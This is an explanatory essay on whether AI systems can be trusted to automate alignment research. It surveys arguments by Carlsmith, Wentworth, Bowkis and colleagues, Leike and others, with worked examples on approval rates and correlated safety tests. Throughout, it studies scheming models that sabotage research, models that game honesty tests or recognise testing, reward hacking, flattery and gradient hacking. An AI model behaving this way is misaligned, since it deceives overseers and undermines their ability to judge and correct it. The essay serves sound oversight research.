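This works only if strictness removes unsound papers faster than sound ones. In the example, the approval rate falls to a ninth for sound papers and to a sixtieth for unsound ones. But if the surviving unsound papers are persuasive and nobody can see their flaws, a higher standard of persuasion may not remove them. Judging all 1,000 papers also takes either a lot of human time or AI reviewers that the overseers already trust.

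### Kosoy's argument from the marketplace of ideas

In her review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, appeals to marketplaces of ideas. She argues that if validating ideas were no easier than generating them, a correct solution to alignment would be no more convincing than a false one. It could still become popular, but not because it was correct.

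Her argument has a simple form in terms of the approval rates. If being correct gave a paper no advantage, overseers would approve sound and unsound papers at the same rate, so $s = u$ and

$$\frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)\,u} = q$$

The approved papers would then be no better than the whole pile. The success of science is good evidence that experts do better than this, at least in established fields. But a developer needs more than $s > u$. The original overseers in the example gave merit a lot of weight, yet most of the papers they approved were unsound.

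Researchers in established fields have also had much more time than alignment researchers to learn how to judge new work. Cryptographers can assess a new cipher partly because people in their field have spent decades discovering how ciphers break. Even so, nobody has proved that AES, a widely used encryption standard, is secure.

Kosoy claims only that outsourcing could have some value under "half-plausible conditions". These are a very cautious developer, an AI whose skill at explaining carries over to alignment research, and safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build. Her best hope against a deceptive expert is a form of debate between AIs, but this depends on favourable assumptions about how hard deception is, and the AI could still have acquired the wrong objective in training. Easier validation therefore helps most with an AI that is already trying to be helpful.

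### Flaws that buyers never notice

In a 2024 post, Wentworth looks for the one difference in belief that explains most of his disagreements with Christiano. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth thinks the things in his own house show the opposite. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He hadn't noticed these flaws when he bought the product, so they didn't affect his choice, and the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them.

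In the discussion, he gives the example of a badly placed screen that makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, his neck hurts later, and he has to investigate to find out why. He expects AI-produced alignment research to have the same kind of flaw, because the overseers won't know what to pay attention to. He puts the probability that Christiano is right about verification near zero, but still sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work.

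Christiano did not reply under the post. One commenter says he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since joining the US government, so his published views may be out of date. Another, who thinks the post misrepresents him, says Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

The main reply in the discussion is that Wentworth attacks the claim that verification is easy, but the claim at issue is that it is easier than generation. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. This answers the household examples well, since someone with an uncomfortable chair can still sit on it and probably couldn't have made a better one.

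This answer is weaker for alignment, where one hidden flaw could be fatal. Wentworth says people can't safely outsource aligning a system if their survival depends on even one property of it that they can't verify, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them. Overseers could verify that the honesty method is cheap, easy to use and effective on every present model, and it could still fail on the stronger one.

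The commenter who made the reply also argues that developers should outsource alignment research even if verification is hard. Suppose they have an AI twice as smart as people and must align one four times as smart. If they failed to align the first AI, further research by humans alone is unlikely to rescue them. If they succeeded, they surely have a better chance with its help than without it. The commenter acknowledges that this argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. If developers can postpone the stronger model, they have reason to do so when they can't verify a paper. Even if they can't postpone it, an aligned AI can still give them a wrong answer, and they may trust that answer more than their own uncertain work.

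Part of the disagreement is about how soon mistakes become visible. One commenter suggests that bad chairs are a poor comparison because their harm takes years to appear, whereas code tests and proof checks give quick results. An engineer with 45 years of experience replies that people recognised the problems with supersonic passenger planes, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil only after building and selling them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research adds that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess whether a system is aligned.

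Another commenter proposes looking at how well people judge arguments about alignment now, since human debate on the subject is the closest available thing to AIs debating it. Wentworth and Christiano have both watched that debate for years and presumably agree that it often settles nothing. The commenter expects Christiano to concede this problem but argue that superhuman debaters would improve matters enough.

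## The case for automating testable research first

Carlsmith also sees the long disagreements among alignment researchers as a reason to be wary of human judgement, so he wants AI to begin with questions that people can settle by experiment.

He published *Can we safely automate alignment research?* in April 2025, before Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. The essay's argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

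1. It is much easier to automate a kind of research in a way people can trust if they can tell whether the AI is doing it well.
2. People judge research fairly well when they can use experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and much less well when they can only think and argue about it.
3. A large part of alignment research is open to experiment, so developers have a good chance of automating that part at the level of top human experts.
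4. Experiments can also show how well a method of judging research works, including methods for judging conceptual research.
5. Building an AI that can do all of alignment research at this level probably doesn't require major advances that people could judge only by argument.

If developers first automate empirical research and then do a lot of it, they have a real chance of automating conceptual alignment research too.

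Judgement matters for automation partly because developers can train an AI directly on what people think of its work. Even without such training, they can try changes and keep the ones that help. If their judgement is poor, they may end up with an AI that plays to their biases or cheats on their tests. They may also have no idea what to think of its work, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness. Overseers who are clueless about the honesty paper at least know that they can't judge it, unlike overseers whose biases it flatters.

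### A number, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts fields of research by how people judge the work. In the fields that are easiest to judge, they check whether a number improved. For example, cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts internet text, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the words that come next. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, has many such measures. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on a task or flatters its user.

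In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, and what to try next. He still trusts human judgement here because these sciences have made clear progress and their experts agree about a lot of it. He thinks they succeed because scientists can repeatedly test their ideas against new data and can check mathematics fairly reliably even without a computer. Fields that lack these advantages seem to have more trouble. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

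Most empirical alignment research looks to him like normal science. In one of his examples, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Other researchers can repeat the training, propose explanations and test whether those explanations predict what happens with different data. They also have better access to their subject than biologists do, since they can read and change anything inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. The experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research, although this would change if researchers had to repeat the compute-intensive early stages of training.

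He worries mainly about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. He believes that thinking helps and that fields such as philosophy and politics have made some progress. But disagreement in those fields is widespread and long-lasting, so he is wary of relying on human judgement of conceptual research.

An alignment MVP would only need to match top human experts, and philosophers agree more about which papers are good than about which conclusions are true. So overseers might be able to train an AI to do good conceptual work before they know the answers. But they would still need the answer for the honesty paper, because a paper can be as good as any human expert's and still be wrong about the stronger model.

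A commenter on the essay considers the three categories a distraction, because all that matters is how easy progress is to verify. The commenter argues that some scientists have the judgement to work out what is going on from hints and indirect evidence, and then gather more and more direct evidence until everybody else has to accept their conclusions. Philosophers can't do this, in the commenter's view, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain what makes some work easier to verify, and he considers experiments and formal methods among the most important factors.

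The commenter's account also implies that a developer who looks for the best experts to judge an AI's conceptual alignment papers may pick the wrong ones. In an experimental field, results gradually show whose judgement to trust, but they mostly don't in conceptual alignment research.

### Judging the work or the way it was made

Overseers can evaluate research in two ways. They can examine the work itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or consider how and by whom it was made, which he calls process-focused evaluation. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

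Most judgements use both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this is good evidence only because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove little. A manager reviewing an employee's code might catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest.

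People can judge few kinds of work without assuming anything about the source. Factoring is one, because anyone can check the factors of 8,633, whoever proposed them. The usual tests of a new solar cell are convincing partly because the cell comes from an ordinary company, which isn't clever enough to design one that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Scalable oversight mainly improves judgement of the work itself. Besides using debate and splitting a question into parts, a developer can train AI systems to imitate human judgements, write the standards down as principles for an AI to follow, or train an AI to reproduce the verdicts of a very thorough, expensive evaluation. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for every gap in understanding. A large team of ordinary crowd workers would probably fail to judge new research in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and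 listen to AI systems debate it. At this stage, however, the plan only requires overseers to judge work at the level of top human experts, which should be substantially easier than judging superhuman work.

When overseers can't judge a piece of work, they can ask whether the AI is likely to do that kind of work well. Suppose overseers can check an AI's answers to physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train it on level 1 and test it on level 2, and the results are some evidence of how it will do on level 3. They can also examine the AI's internal workings to try to find out what it is thinking or aiming at. If they could see that it was trying its hardest to do good research, they would have a reason to trust the work even if they couldn't follow it.

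Carlsmith notes that the physics experiment doesn't work if the AI deliberately manipulates the results. A commenter replies that the experiment could mislead people even if the AI doesn't. Training might teach a system to produce answers that look good to people. Those answers could match the correct ones on levels 1 and 2 and differ only at level 3, where nobody can see the difference.

Researchers can partly deal with this by using training graders who are worse at the task than the people who check the results. If the weak graders approve level 2 answers that fail when checked against the known solutions, the AI has learned to please its graders. This works only if the weak graders make the same kinds of mistakes that the best experts make at level 3.

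### Using experiments to improve judgement

Under this plan, developers first automate empirical alignment research, with people judging the results much as they judge other science. They then use these automated researchers to test and improve ways of judging the rest of alignment research. Carlsmith proposes several experiments for this second step. Most start with a question whose answer the experimenters know but the overseers don't.

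One experiment uses research results that are missing from the AI's training data, either because the developers held them out or because they are too recent. For example, physicists who don't know string theory well would work with an AI that is better at it to try to reproduce a recent result in the field. If one method of oversight leads them to the right result more often than another, that is evidence that it works better. The experimenters could also have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another argue for a false one, and test which form of debate leads a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth.

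These experiments are harder to run for conceptual research, because people rarely know the answers. Carlsmith suggests having philosophers write subtly bad arguments, then testing whether readers who missed the flaws can find them with AI help. For views about the future, researchers could ask an AI to forecast events after its training data ended and compare its forecasts with what happened. They could also train a new model only on data up to an earlier date, at much greater expense. A more speculative idea is to build a simulated civilisation, have an AI predict its future and then run the simulation.

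Planted mistakes could supply a number that overseers otherwise lack, the rate $u$ at which they approve unsound papers. In the earlier example, with 20 sound papers in every 100, overseers could approve at most 2.5 percent of the unsound ones if they wanted 90 percent of approved papers to be sound. Suppose researchers plant a serious error in each of $n$ alignment papers and the overseers, with help from AI critics, reject them all. If $u$ were really 2.5 percent, this would happen with probability $(1-0.025)^n$. For the test to rule out a rate that high or higher with 95 percent confidence, the probability has to be no more than 5 percent:

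$$(1-0.025)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 119$$

The overseers would have to reject 119 bad papers in a row. Automated researchers would write that many convincing fakes much faster than people, and could repeat the test for every new method of oversight.

The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones. If the overseers approve 2.5 percent of papers with planted errors but 40 percent of the AI's own unsound papers, only 36 percent of the papers they approve are sound. Such a gap is likely if developers trained the AI on the same overseers' approval. The forecasts avoid this problem because nobody has to invent the mistakes. But they mostly concern events a few months or years away in a world much like the present one, and the honesty paper is about a kind of model that doesn't exist.

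Automated researchers could also help people learn when to trust an AI whose work they can't judge. Carlsmith imagines a kind of psychology for models, in which AI systems test how a model behaves in a huge range of situations, look for patterns in its behavior and see how different training changes those patterns. He expects people could learn a great deal this way. He is less sure how much they would gain from large amounts of research on models' internal workings, but thinks it could plausibly be a lot.

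One commenter asks how a better understanding of model behaviour would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution to alignment. At best, it would help indirectly, by showing that the AI tends to reason well and report its doubts on such questions, so overseers could give its opinion more weight. They already treat a trusted colleague's opinion this way, but they have seen how many of the colleague's earlier opinions turned out. For untestable ideas, neither the colleague nor the AI has much of a record.

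### The comparison with capabilities research

Carlsmith takes some comfort in the same problems affecting other work. A model that cheats on programming tasks also hinders people who want to automate capabilities research, and a flattering model could persuade them to adopt a bad plan for building more capable AI. Poor judgement would therefore slow progress in capabilities as well as in alignment. Companies that want AI to cure cancer or design products also have to judge vague, difficult work, so they will spend a lot of money on learning how, and alignment researchers could use the methods they develop.

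He thinks this reassurance has limits. If a mistake ruins a training run, developers lose time and money and try again, but if it hides a flaw in the case for a model's safety, they may not get another chance. The help could also come too late, because companies may automate capabilities research first, as the quickest way to better AI, and turn to biology only when their systems are much more powerful and dangerous.

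The commenter who noted that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue also thinks these differences may be permanent, because capabilities research can always recover from a failure and no amount of effort may be enough to make alignment research as easy to automate. The commenter concludes that society will need laws or strong social norms to slow capabilities research, since the developers least worried about the risk will otherwise go ahead as fast as they can. Carlsmith basically agreed, replying that capabilities research may very well be easier to automate and that restraint is extremely important even if developers do automate alignment research.

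Another commenter doubts that commercial pressure will produce the methods alignment needs. Suppose an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if the account ever yields $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits a year and checks for law-breaking or other tricks before pressing the button. The owner doesn't need to know how to judge business plans. If an AI can pursue such a distant reward, companies could automate most of the economy and still be unable to judge difficult research.

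Carlsmith argues in the essay that training on such distant results is slow and provides few examples to learn from. The commenter answers that people reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. If the commenter is right about what AI will be able to do, the economic incentives that reassure Carlsmith are weaker than they seem.

A reward of this kind is little use for the honesty paper, because developers would have to build the stronger model to learn whether the AI had earned it. MONA also rules out such rewards. The overseers therefore have to judge the paper in advance, which is a skill the rest of the economy may not need.

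### Repeatable measurements of the wrong thing

Wentworth disputes the claim that people can rely on experiments even in normal science. He wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the people behind the shorter figure had measured how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between two neurons and assumed that reabsorption was the main cause. He believes that the chemical mostly drifts out of the gap, in which case their experiment didn't measure reabsorption time.

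Wentworth imagines a scientist who considers only questions that experiments can answer. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two figures. She tries other methods, and most give about 10 milliseconds, but the 1 millisecond result persists. She concludes that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. She never considers that one of the experiments doesn't measure reabsorption. Wentworth expects that some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research have the same fault, though he doesn't know which ones.

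Every laboratory that repeats the experiments in the honesty paper might get the same excellent score, but the score might show only that the model detects when somebody is testing its honesty.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can judge it, so he replied that the neurotransmitter case belongs to normal science. Suspecting that the shorter figure measures something else takes conceptual thinking, but if an AI suggested this, researchers could plausibly test it, perhaps by blocking reabsorption and checking whether the chemical still disappears within a millisecond.

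This is a good answer for errors that somebody points out. Wentworth then asked how people could know that an AI doesn't miss such errors all the time. When he asks a model whether a paper lacks an important idea, he can usually check an idea it names, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. Models had already failed him in this way by praising his work without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

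One commenter proposed a lower standard, under which the AI only has to mention the problems it knows about, or not miss many more than human researchers do. Researchers could test the second condition by planting errors in papers, at least for kinds of error that people already understand. They could not have planted the neurotransmitter error before someone thought of it, but afterwards they could plant similar errors in other papers.

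In a later reply, Carlsmith argued that without scheming this is much like getting an AI to suggest a better design for language models. He wanted reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than capabilities research or other sciences, and he didn't count "generic pessimism" about reinforcement learning as one. Wentworth roughly agreed. He added that if present methods can't make AI good at conceptual thinking, it won't be much good at normal science either, and that the methods that do succeed may produce AI very different from today's language models. Carlsmith accepted that this could undermine assumptions in the essay. He still expects alignment to be about as hard to automate as other fields unless someone gives a reason why it is harder, and he thinks the difficulty of judging conceptual work is probably one.

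The case for automating empirical research still looks fairly strong after this exchange, since an AI that misses as many errors as a good biologist would still be very useful. It would be less useful to an overseer who has to decide on the honesty paper. A biologist who believes the wrong figure can correct it years later, but the overseer has to know beforehand that nobody has missed anything important.

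### Whether the plan is circular

Carlsmith concedes that developers will need much conceptual research before they can build a safe superintelligence. They will have to judge strategies, descriptions of possible dangers and new ways of thinking about the problem that nobody can test straight away. He also concedes that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual even for an alignment MVP. If the AI might be scheming, overseers need stricter standards, because it could sabotage its research or withhold good work, and they can infer less from its performance in other fields.

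This looks circular. People want an AI that can do conceptual research because they have trouble judging such research themselves, but to trust the AI they have to judge a conceptual argument. Carlsmith replies that people may not need to do a lot of conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it, just as they wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that the main need is more empirical work of the kind researchers already do.

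One commenter suspects that the plan is an unintentional "shell game" about which work comes before the alignment MVP and which comes after. By definition, an alignment MVP does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research, including checking that the pieces form a workable plan. Yet the essay also suggests that developers could keep AI systems from scheming by using them for limited, short-term tasks. The commenter also asks how the plan can quickly turn computing power into research if people are still needed.

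Carlsmith replied that readers may assume a more capable AI, one that makes and pursues long-term plans and is ready to take over from people entirely. He wrote that very little in his analysis depends on short-sighted AI. People could also review the research as it happens and step in only when they find a problem, so they needn't slow it down much.

The reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes the plan less suitable for approval-bounded AI. An overseer who steps in only after finding a problem has let the earlier steps go ahead without approval. If the AI has to wait for approval, the commenter's worry about speed applies again. And if people need an AI that is ready to take over entirely, they have to establish more about it before relying on it.

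The plan is not strictly circular, because neither step requires people to trust the AI's judgement on conceptual questions in advance. In the first step they get their answers from experiments, and in the second they test their methods on questions whose answers they already know.

But someone eventually has to decide that a method which works on planted errors, old forecasts and string theory will also work on arguments about models that don't exist yet. No experiment can settle this before the decision, so by Carlsmith's definition it is a conceptual judgement. He points out that people often make reliable predictions about cases they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife even if he has never handed Bob one. That confidence rests on long experience of Bob and of other people, including people with knives, but nobody has experience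 of systems much more capable than humans.

The plan therefore replaces many hard conceptual judgements with a few about whether the tests carry over. These are probably easier, because overseers would have a lot of evidence about how often each method fails and on what kinds of question. But they are also more dangerous to get wrong, because a mistake about a method could affect every paper that overseers approve with its help, while misjudging a single paper affects only that paper. Bowkis and colleagues expect such systematic errors to go undetected in alignment research, even when no AI is scheming.

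## The case that honest AI researchers could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues assume that none of the AI systems doing the research is scheming, and ask whether developers could still come to believe that a dangerous model is safe. Under this assumption, the systems could still misbehave in ways that need no hidden objective, such as cheating on a test. The assumption may be true of some recent systems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case.

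Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a failure that looks like success, so they also set aside the possibility that people and AI together find no way to align the next model. Developers would know if that happened and could stop.

In their account, all the research leads up to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, given the evidence. The honesty paper would be one piece of that evidence. The assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's verdict after reading everything. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that if developers put the risk at 1 percent for each of a hundred models, about one of them turns out to be scheming. If the new model will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

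### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike divided tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria of success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one on which reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Few people could say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone recognises one, so developers can train an AI on people's judgements. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

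When reviewers share a bias, consulting more of them makes the developer more confident without correcting the bias. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Polling more of them would not have exposed the error.

Measuring alignment is one of these tasks. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to use proxies, such as questions that test honesty, small models deliberately made to misbehave, or probes that read a model's internal states. Somebody then has to judge how far the results apply to the AI the researchers care about. If the model in the honesty paper tells the truth in 98 percent of tests, it may be honest, it may have recognised the tests, or it may be honest only about the subjects they cover.

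A commenter who works on testing AI in physical systems thinks people can supervise part of this task better than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and they have methods for finding kinds of situation they missed. This could reveal subjects missing from the honesty tests. The commenter concedes that wide coverage doesn't make a test relevant to alignment, and expects the hardest cases to be systems that behave differently because they are being measured.

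Some work that looks crisp also depends on fuzzy judgements. An AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up and how to interpret the results. Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, raised this with Leike in an online discussion, arguing that overseers can't check the fuzzy decisions separately when they occur throughout the research. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much. But he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment, and said the field had made little progress on it.

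### Ten papers with a shared assumption

Developers can also combine the evidence wrongly, even if every paper's stated uncertainty is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, for example that training mainly selects one of the characters a model has learned from human writing. If that theory is wrong, all ten results could be wrong together, so developers who treat them as independent would be too confident. The paper gives no numbers for this case.

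Suppose developers start with a 50 percent chance that the model is scheming. Ten papers each report a different test, and the model passes all ten. A safe model always passes. The tests share one assumption, which has a 90 percent chance of being true. A scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others, if the assumption is true, and passes every test if it is false.

A scheming model therefore has a $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$ chance of passing any one test. Developers who treat the tests as independent multiply this figure by itself ten times:

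$$P(\text{scheming}\mid\text{ten passes}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.55^{10}}{0.5\times 0.55^{10} + 0.5\times 1} \approx 0.25\%$$

To get the right answer, they have to consider separately what happens if the assumption is true and if it is false:

$$P(\text{ten passes}\mid\text{scheming}) = 0.9\times 0.5^{10} + 0.1\times 1 \approx 0.101$$

$$P(\text{scheming}\mid\text{ten passes}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.101}{0.5\times 0.101 + 0.5\times 1} \approx 9.2\%$$

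The risk is about 36 times as high as the developers think, although they were right about the reliability of every single test.

| Tests passed | Risk if treated as independent | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

More tests of the same kind can't bring the risk below about 9.1 percent, because a scheming model would pass all of them if the assumption is false. A study of the assumption itself would be far more useful. If the study raised the developers' confidence in the assumption from 90 to 99 percent, the same ten passes would leave a risk of about 1.1 percent.

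One commenter thinks the paper exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. People who know that AI research contains errors will trust it less, and they might learn no more from millions of AI papers than from thousands by humans. On this view, the errors mostly make automation less productive, and the developers' beliefs change little.

In the example, trusting every paper less helps at first. If developers assume that a scheming model passes each test 80 percent of the time, rather than 55 percent, they estimate the risk at 9.7 percent after ten papers, which is almost right. But after twenty papers they estimate it at 1.1 percent, when the true risk is still 9.1 percent. Trusting each paper less protects developers only while there are few papers, and AI researchers would produce a great many.

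The calculation also depends on someone knowing that the assumption exists. Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared method for reading a model's internal states. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose papers A and B each have an independent 50 percent chance of being wrong, and C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three look unrelated, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. New connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that had ruled this out could be wrong at once.

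Another commenter compares the problem to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated how loans would default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the combined position was disastrous when conditions changed. The commenter doubts that better aggregation would have helped, because nobody had an incentive to question the framing that determined what counted as evidence.

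### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also misread proxies and overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI's errors to be harder to find than human errors, and limiting the AI by human approval would affect each reason differently.

When an AI is trained on approval, the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. MONA doesn't remove this problem and could make it worse, because it bases the reward on the overseer's forecast instead of later results. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers eventually to invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that uses it. MONA removes the incentive to choose a flattering measure, such as the easy honesty test, but the agent could still choose a bad one by mistake. Developers could instead use approval only to decide what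 the AI may do, without training it on those decisions. The AI would then have less opportunity to learn which errors overseers miss, but overseers choosing among many proposals would still tend to pick persuasive ones.

An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make. It might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. A reviewer who has only worked with people might not think to look for this. Models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its origin in ways a human reviewer would never check. Approval in advance does little to prevent these mistakes, because an overseer approves the experiment for its design and is unlikely to consider a file name part of it.

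Copies of one model share their weights, training data and any biases they acquired from their rewards, so their papers are likely to contain the same errors. An approval limit probably makes this worse, since every paper has to satisfy the same overseer. Several overseers who work separately could help if they don't share biases. Leike agreed with Pfau that correlated errors are a worry. He expects that for a while people will still evaluate the important results and be able to change the models' instructions to avoid the errors they find. That works for errors people notice, but an assumption the copies share may never produce a result that looks wrong.

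AI researchers would also produce more work than people can read carefully. An assessment that draws on thousands of papers has more hidden connections than one that draws on ten, and reviewers under pressure make more mistakes. An approval limit could remove most of this problem by making the AI wait for the overseer, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes automation attractive. The problem would return if developers responded by hurrying the overseer or handing most of the reviewing to AI.

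Finally, a solution that works for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. It might use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from large amounts of data. Overseers who approve only what they understand would reject such a solution even if it were correct. If they approve it anyway because the AI has been right before, they have to assume that its record on easier questions carries over to this one.

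### Whether developers can learn from mistakes

In most fields, people don't have to get these judgements right the first time. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Psychologists correct their errors less reliably, because their hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues say alignment lacks this kind of safe feedback, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

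The paper cites a note by a colleague at the AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), which describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while a petri dish experiment is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. Developers who want an AI that makes money can test it on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and then by having it try to raise a company's value. Each test is more direct and costs more if it goes wrong, but the developers can usually survive a failure and try again. The direct test of a superintelligence's alignment would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. Griffin is more cautious than the paper and says only that alignment "might not" have reasonably safe feedback.

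Some researchers think people working on alignment can already test solutions and learn from failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he writes of alignment that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and writes that researchers can try out solutions on models built to misbehave.

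Experience with recent models supports them to some extent. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning showed worrying behaviour, including high rates of deception in tests of OpenAI's o1. People noticed this and could work on it, so the claim that alignment has no safe feedback is too strong for today's systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the industry has learned to observe and work on the failures of present models, but he adds in *Import AI 461* (2026) that it will need better methods to be confident about AI that builds large parts of its own successors.

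Developers can learn from a failure only if they see it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software company whose manager tries to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the number falls but customers have the same problems as before. Human feedback could train an AI to hide its faults in the same way. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defends trial and error but acknowledges a similar risk in repeated testing. If developers use the same tests many times, they begin to select for models that pass those tests, and the tests become less reliable.

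People may also have seen only the failures that are easy to spot. According to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, the misaligned characters that models have shown so far are all easy to recognise as misaligned. A commenter replies that recognising them won't get much harder, because such characters come from a model's training text and have human-level abilities. That is a reason to expect familiar kinds of bad behaviour, but it doesn't cover objectives that a model acquires later through reinforcement learning.

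Geoffrey Irving, another of the four authors, says in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026) that until models surpass human intelligence, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, he expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Leike, whom Transformer also quotes, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

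Gradual progress would make a false shared assumption more likely to cause a small, visible failure before a large one. It can't guarantee this, since a scheming model has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. Developers could therefore safely correct many mistakes and still have no warning of the one that matters most to an overall safety assessment.

### Two unfinished ways out

If developers can't count on correcting such a mistake later, they need AI researchers that do well from the start on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Training on human approval alone won't produce such researchers. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives and consider both unfinished.

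Developers could train an AI on tasks they can check and hope the skill generalises to tasks they can't, as in Carlsmith's physics experiment. For example, they might want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since an AI that predicts them well may have learned what drives a model's behaviour. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI has only learned to predict the results of bad tests. And developers can't measure how well the skill generalised unless they can already judge the experiments the AI designs.

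Bowkis and colleagues aren't reassured that broader training will eventually take care of all fuzzy tasks just because models have become good at some, such as writing. They argue that people can judge writing fairly well and so can train a model on it directly. They worry less about the move from training to real use, since developers can keep training a model on the work it does there. Developers still need either a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over or a better way to judge the difficult tasks.

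Scalable oversight could produce better judgements by splitting a difficult question into easier ones, but some of those will still be fuzzy. For instance, an overseer might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model provides about whether the next model is scheming. Splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how far that is true of alignment research.

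Combining the answers is also a problem. In a debate, AI systems break a claim into steps of a deductive argument, and a judge can reject the claim by finding one bad step. An overall safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the ten-paper example, ten separate debates could correctly establish that a scheming model passes each test 55 percent of the time, and the overseer could still multiply those probabilities as if the tests were independent and get a risk of 0.25 percent.

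Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can predict sets of related events, which would show directly how well they combine related evidence. They also propose having one team use an AI to hide errors across a collection of papers while another team uses AI to look for them. A third project would replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Developers would reward studies that allowed a separate AI to predict the original conclusions. Overseers would have much less to read and fewer papers to combine. But the new studies could score well and still repeat an assumption that every original paper shared, so overseers would need to test that assumption separately.

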